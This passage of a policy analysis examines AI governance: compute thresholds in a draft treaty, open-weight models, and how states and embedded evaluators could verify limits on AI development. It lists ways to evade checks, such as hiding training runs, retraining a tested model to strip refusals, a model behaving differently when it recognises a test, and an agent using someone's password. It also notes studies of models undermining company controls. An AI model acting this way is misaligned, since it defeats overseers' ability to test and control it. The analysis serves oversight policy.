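The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would perform roughly 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fifth of what the ban allows. If algorithms became five times more efficient, they could train in a year a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. That improvement would take about 18 months at the draft's rate of threefold a year, and less than a year at the sixfold rate. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the draft says monitoring them would be undesirable even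 if it were possible.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself, equal to roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would not restrain it.

The draft would rely on intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers to police research, and argues that this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored training, so an unfamiliar algorithm there would be evidence of forbidden research. This is a clever way to detect research, but it wouldn't reveal experiments below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. The 16 unmonitored chips could perform that many operations in less than three weeks.

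In 1922, experts told the Washington naval conference that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases. The draft, however, cites governments' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. Such research is a narrower field than machine learning, which people use to study proteins, forecast weather and translate languages. The draft would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars and keep the restrictions as narrow as possible, though it says they might have to be fairly broad within AI.

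The draft acknowledges other drawbacks of the halt. It might last for decades and would delay useful advances. It would also cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor training, but the draft argues that a few people in control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

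Whether the research ban is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The draft treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance far lower could reasonably reject the ban. But a treaty that capped compute and left research free would have to lower its cap regularly, and would probably last only as long as governments could still find and monitor the smaller and smaller clusters it covered.

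### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was wider, at six to seven months.

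These gaps limit what a rule on a few named developers can achieve. If the cyber gap stays the same, by about June 2027 people will be able to download a model with the hacking skills of the best public closed models of November 2026. The filters and monitors in the companies' frameworks won't help much then, because a developer can't impose them on copies that people have downloaded.

According to the draft treaty, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. If Raschka's measure is a fair guide, the six-month estimate may now be too long.

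A short delay still has some value. Defenders could use six months to find and fix many of the flaws a new model would expose. Followers also learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped, though nobody knows by how much.

A compute threshold has an advantage over a list of companies because it covers a new company as soon as that company trains a large enough model. But DeepSeek-R1 was below all three legal thresholds. The EU can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. This can cover some models that the threshold misses, but it brings back the problem of judging what a model can do.

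### Should the thresholds be fixed or revisable?

The argument for revision is strongest for compute thresholds. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning to add Novichok agents to the schedules. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about twentyfold in that time. A threshold that only a treaty conference could change would be out of date before the delegates agreed on a new one. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's law requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.

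Capability thresholds also need some correction as people learn more. Anthropic, for example, improved its threshold when it clarified the ambiguous text about doubled progress.

The danger is that a company may loosen a threshold as its models approach it. GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic had said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In the current text, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

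Open-weight models lag only briefly behind the leading models, which shows that the competitive pressure is real. Every company will face this pressure when it reaches an inconvenient threshold, so a promise that can be dropped because of it offers little protection. Smaller changes can also weaken a commitment. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed tests, which is sensible, but it also made the rule easier to keep.

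A fixed threshold at least lets outsiders see when a developer has crossed it or moved it. It also gives competitors a point to agree on, as "no gas" did for armies. Both advantages depend on clear wording, because a vague threshold can loosen in practice while its text stays the same.

Thresholds should probably be easy to tighten and hard to loosen, and the companies they bind should not decide when to loosen them. A law could lower its compute threshold automatically, for example by a factor of six each year, unless an independent body found that progress had slowed. Starting from 10²⁶, the threshold would fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. If the true rate of progress were only threefold, the threshold would by then be a quarter of what it needed to be, and it would impose duties on developers whose models posed much less risk. Even at the right rate, it would eventually cover university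 laboratories.

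## Could anyone check that limits on AI are kept?

A compute threshold restrains developers only if someone can tell when they have crossed it. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because their chips need a building, cooling and a lot of power.

A forbidden use of a finished model leaves much less evidence. If a police force uses a chatbot to compile files on protesters, the only trace may be records on the computers of whoever runs the model. A single forbidden action by an AI agent, such as logging in with someone else's password, may leave only a few lines in a log.

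Operators may also lose the ability to read such records. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes services built on confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a customer's data hidden even from the company running the computer. Microsoft has one, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar services. This protects customers but makes it harder for the company to look for misuse. OpenAI's partial solution is an automated safety review that releases only a few predefined signals.

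### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Owners would declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

- the declared work really happened as described, so that a given model came from the declared code and data;
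- that work complied with the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- there are no undeclared clusters, including chips scattered over many sites.

If all four hold, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so a system that catches 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters has roughly a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat.

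Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of checks, three technical and three dependent on people. Each could in principle cover all four points, so using several would provide backups.

### Chips, cables and power meters

One layer of verification relies on the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate recording the code and data that produced a model. Confidential computing could then let a verifier test the model without seeing its weights. Versions of both features exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic.

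Current chips are probably not secure enough to resist a government that owns them. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. An update usually can't fix a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Another layer would attach separate devices, called network taps, to the connections between chips. Chips constantly exchange data during training, and a random sample of that traffic could reveal work the owner hasn't declared. Both sides could inspect the taps and add them to existing clusters. But engineers still have to find or design suitable taps, and nobody has fully worked out how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. Capturing all the traffic would also require changes to proprietary hardware.

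The last technical layer uses sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. From these readings, the verifier would estimate how much computing the chips did and compare it with the declared total. The verifier would also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but the trusted clusters don't exist yet, and a cheater may be able to invent records that pass the test.

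Sensors are also imprecise. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s and the verifier can account for their work to within 5%. The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 1,000 chips working full time, which over 90 days could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of their rated speed. That is three times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, but less than a third of the EU's threshold. The same sensors could therefore be good enough to check the EU's threshold but not the treaty's limit.

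### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared, meet verifiers regularly and report false statements in private, perhaps for a reward. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could use informants and intercepted messages, with or without the cooperation of the state being checked.

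These methods need little new technology, and similar ones have long been used. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

It is unclear how well relying on insiders to reveal violations would work against a state that vets and watches its staff. The Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its scale was revealed only when one of them defected. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret project will also need fewer people.

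### What inspectors could do before the technology is ready

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) find that most of the technical methods for verifying compliance need years of development. They emphasise that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for these methods. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any.

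*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a forbidden run. AI chips are easier to follow because their supply chain is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a catalogue of such mechanisms, leaves out consumer graphics cards, so tracking of this kind would miss a project that managed to use them.

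A chip's response time could also help prove its location. If a chip answers a message from a trusted server within ten milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 km from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, unlike on-site inspections, which are established and invasive. The paper suggests using export controls to test such methods before a treaty depends on them. However, someone could extract the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers and then fake its location.

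Another proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. The institute's later draft treaty also allows such limits.

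Rules on research would be harder to check, because an experiment may need few chips or none. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such rules, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organisations, and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

### Following one rule through the checks

Suppose states agree to bar wide deployment of any frontier model until it passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The table shows what a verifier would have to establish and how a developer might still cheat.

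| What has to be true | Possible checks | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trained a model on a hidden cluster | Chip tracking, satellites, intelligence | The developer uses smuggled chips or many small sites |
| Declared clusters trained no other frontier model | Taps, sensors, whistleblowers | The run fits within the sensors' margin of error |
| Customers get the same model that passed | Signed certificates, repeating a sample of answers | The developer briefly retrains the model after the test |
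| The test measured the danger | Outside experts run it on a secure cluster | The testers miss an ability, or the model behaves differently because it recognises the test |
| Nobody used the model widely before the test | Usage records, whistleblowers | An army or a company uses it in secret |

Retraining a model after it has been tested may be the easiest way to cheat. A developer could test a model that refuses dangerous requests, then use a little computing to remove the refusals. Most of the verification layers would miss this because they are designed to detect large-scale work. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features and network taps might catch it, if the chips kept the weights encrypted and recorded every use.

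None of the six layers can make the test itself meaningful. An INF inspector could measure a missile stage and compare it with an agreed figure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that there is no measurement of an AI system that experts would accept as conclusive evidence of a future harm. States could therefore confirm that a model had passed the test and still disagree about whether it was safe.

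### Training runs, uses and single actions

Vaynman and Volpe's two properties, distinguishability and integration, help explain why some AI limits are easier to check than others.

A forbidden training run uses the same chips and buildings as a permitted one, and a single cluster may serve scientists, paying customers and an intelligence agency. These facts alone would put training in the "dead zone", where inspectors need deep access but would learn too much from it. A compute limit makes forbidden runs easier to tell from permitted ones, because inspectors only have to establish how large a run was. States could also reduce integration by keeping military work in separate buildings. Training runs are therefore the most promising of the three targets for verification, though mainly for limits well above the sensors' margin of error.

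Deployed uses are much harder to check. A newspaper and a secret police force may both ask a model to summarise thousands of posts about a protest, and only the context shows which use is forbidden. Checking the context means reading customers' requests, which include medical questions, business plans and government work. No state is likely to let a rival do that. Checking is easier when a forbidden use has a visible result, as when a fake nude image circulates.

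Limits on single actions, such as breaking into a computer, can be checked only in part. The victim may find traces on its own computers without access to the operator's. But those traces may not show whether a person or an AI agent was responsible, or what instructions the agent had been given. The operator's logs contain that information, along with a record of everything else the agent did for its users. A national court can order a company to hand over such logs, but one government would find it very hard to get them from another.

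### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, says better monitoring could make a deal on AI less likely. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. This would warn each side about the other's progress without capping it. Daley assumes that both governments want such warnings, but accepts that a country expecting a decisive lead might not want them.

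To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of chip use. The same data could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. Even short compliance reports, collected over months and combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory plans to finish its next model. AI makes such analysis more powerful, and a rival could store the data and analyse it again with better tools.

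Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He compares this with the nuclear test ban talks, where opponents emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but science could not settle how much of the remaining risk was acceptable.

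Baker and colleagues offer the most direct answer, although they wrote before Daley. Their trusted clusters would take in a lot of secret information but release very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". If this worked, inspections would reveal little besides whether the limits were being kept, and Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would then always be possible. Baker and colleagues also note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so governments do sometimes agree to disclose sensitive locations.

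Daley proposes a similar requirement, which he calls filterability. The inspected side should be able to confirm what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system can do this against a hostile state. Nor can any such system control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

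History only partly supports Daley's argument. Better satellites helped make SALT I possible, but each side could use them without the other's permission, so the treaty exposed few additional secrets. Checks inside data centres would need the owner's cooperation, so his concern is stronger there.

Better analysis lets a monitor detect cheating with less access, but it also makes the same access more revealing. The room for agreement shrinks if the second effect is larger than the first. Daley explains why it could be, but doesn't show that it will be. His advice is sound in either case. He suggests that laboratories, chipmakers and governments test monitoring methods together before negotiations begin, as seismologists did for two decades before the nuclear test ban of 1996.

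### What American states require

Checks within a country are easier because a government can compel a company to cooperate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law will allow only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

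These duties depend on the company noticing an incident and deciding that it qualifies. California's definition is narrow in places. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers.

Illinois's law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, so until then outside checks in the United States depend largely on what companies agree to.

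### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a company uses a model internally or whether its monitors work. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in making this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator. But the point is correct, because a rule that covers only released models can't prevent harm during development.

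METR had already tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning.

In September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Its six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

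METR published its first results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

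This finding was awkward for a company whose safety policy treats doubled progress as a threshold, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it. But Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its report on the four companies earlier in the year, METR had said that the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions. The two reports covered different subjects, but the contrast fits Daley's point that deeper access reveals more secrets.

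OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, lists Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

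Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors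 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### How the evaluators compare with weapons inspectors

| | OPCW inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | An organisation that its member states fund | An independent nonprofit | An independent research organisation |
| Basis for access | A treaty | The company's consent | An agreement for four months |
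| Reach | Declared plants, and in principle any other site | Internal tools, data and staff | Agreed models, records and staff |
| Who sees the results | Mainly governments | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions |

Compared with weapons inspectors, AI evaluators are weakest in their right of access. A state that obstructs weapons inspectors, as North Korea did, breaks an obligation and alerts other governments, but Anthropic could end the evaluator METR's access without breaking a treaty.

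Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly for this reason, and also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude some of these employees. INF inspectors had no such conflict, because they worked for the rival government and had a strong reason to look for violations.

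METR's November report shows that an evaluator with these ties can still publish an unwelcome conclusion, but not what would happen if METR found something that threatened the release of a major model.

The evaluators can publish more freely than most weapons inspectors. The OPCW keeps most of its industry inspection reports confidential, and the public never saw the detailed results of New START inspections. But those inspectors gave their evidence to governments that could act on it, while METR's readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see. Anthropic removed that evidence to keep it from competitors, but in an agreement between the United States and China, a competitor would need to see it.
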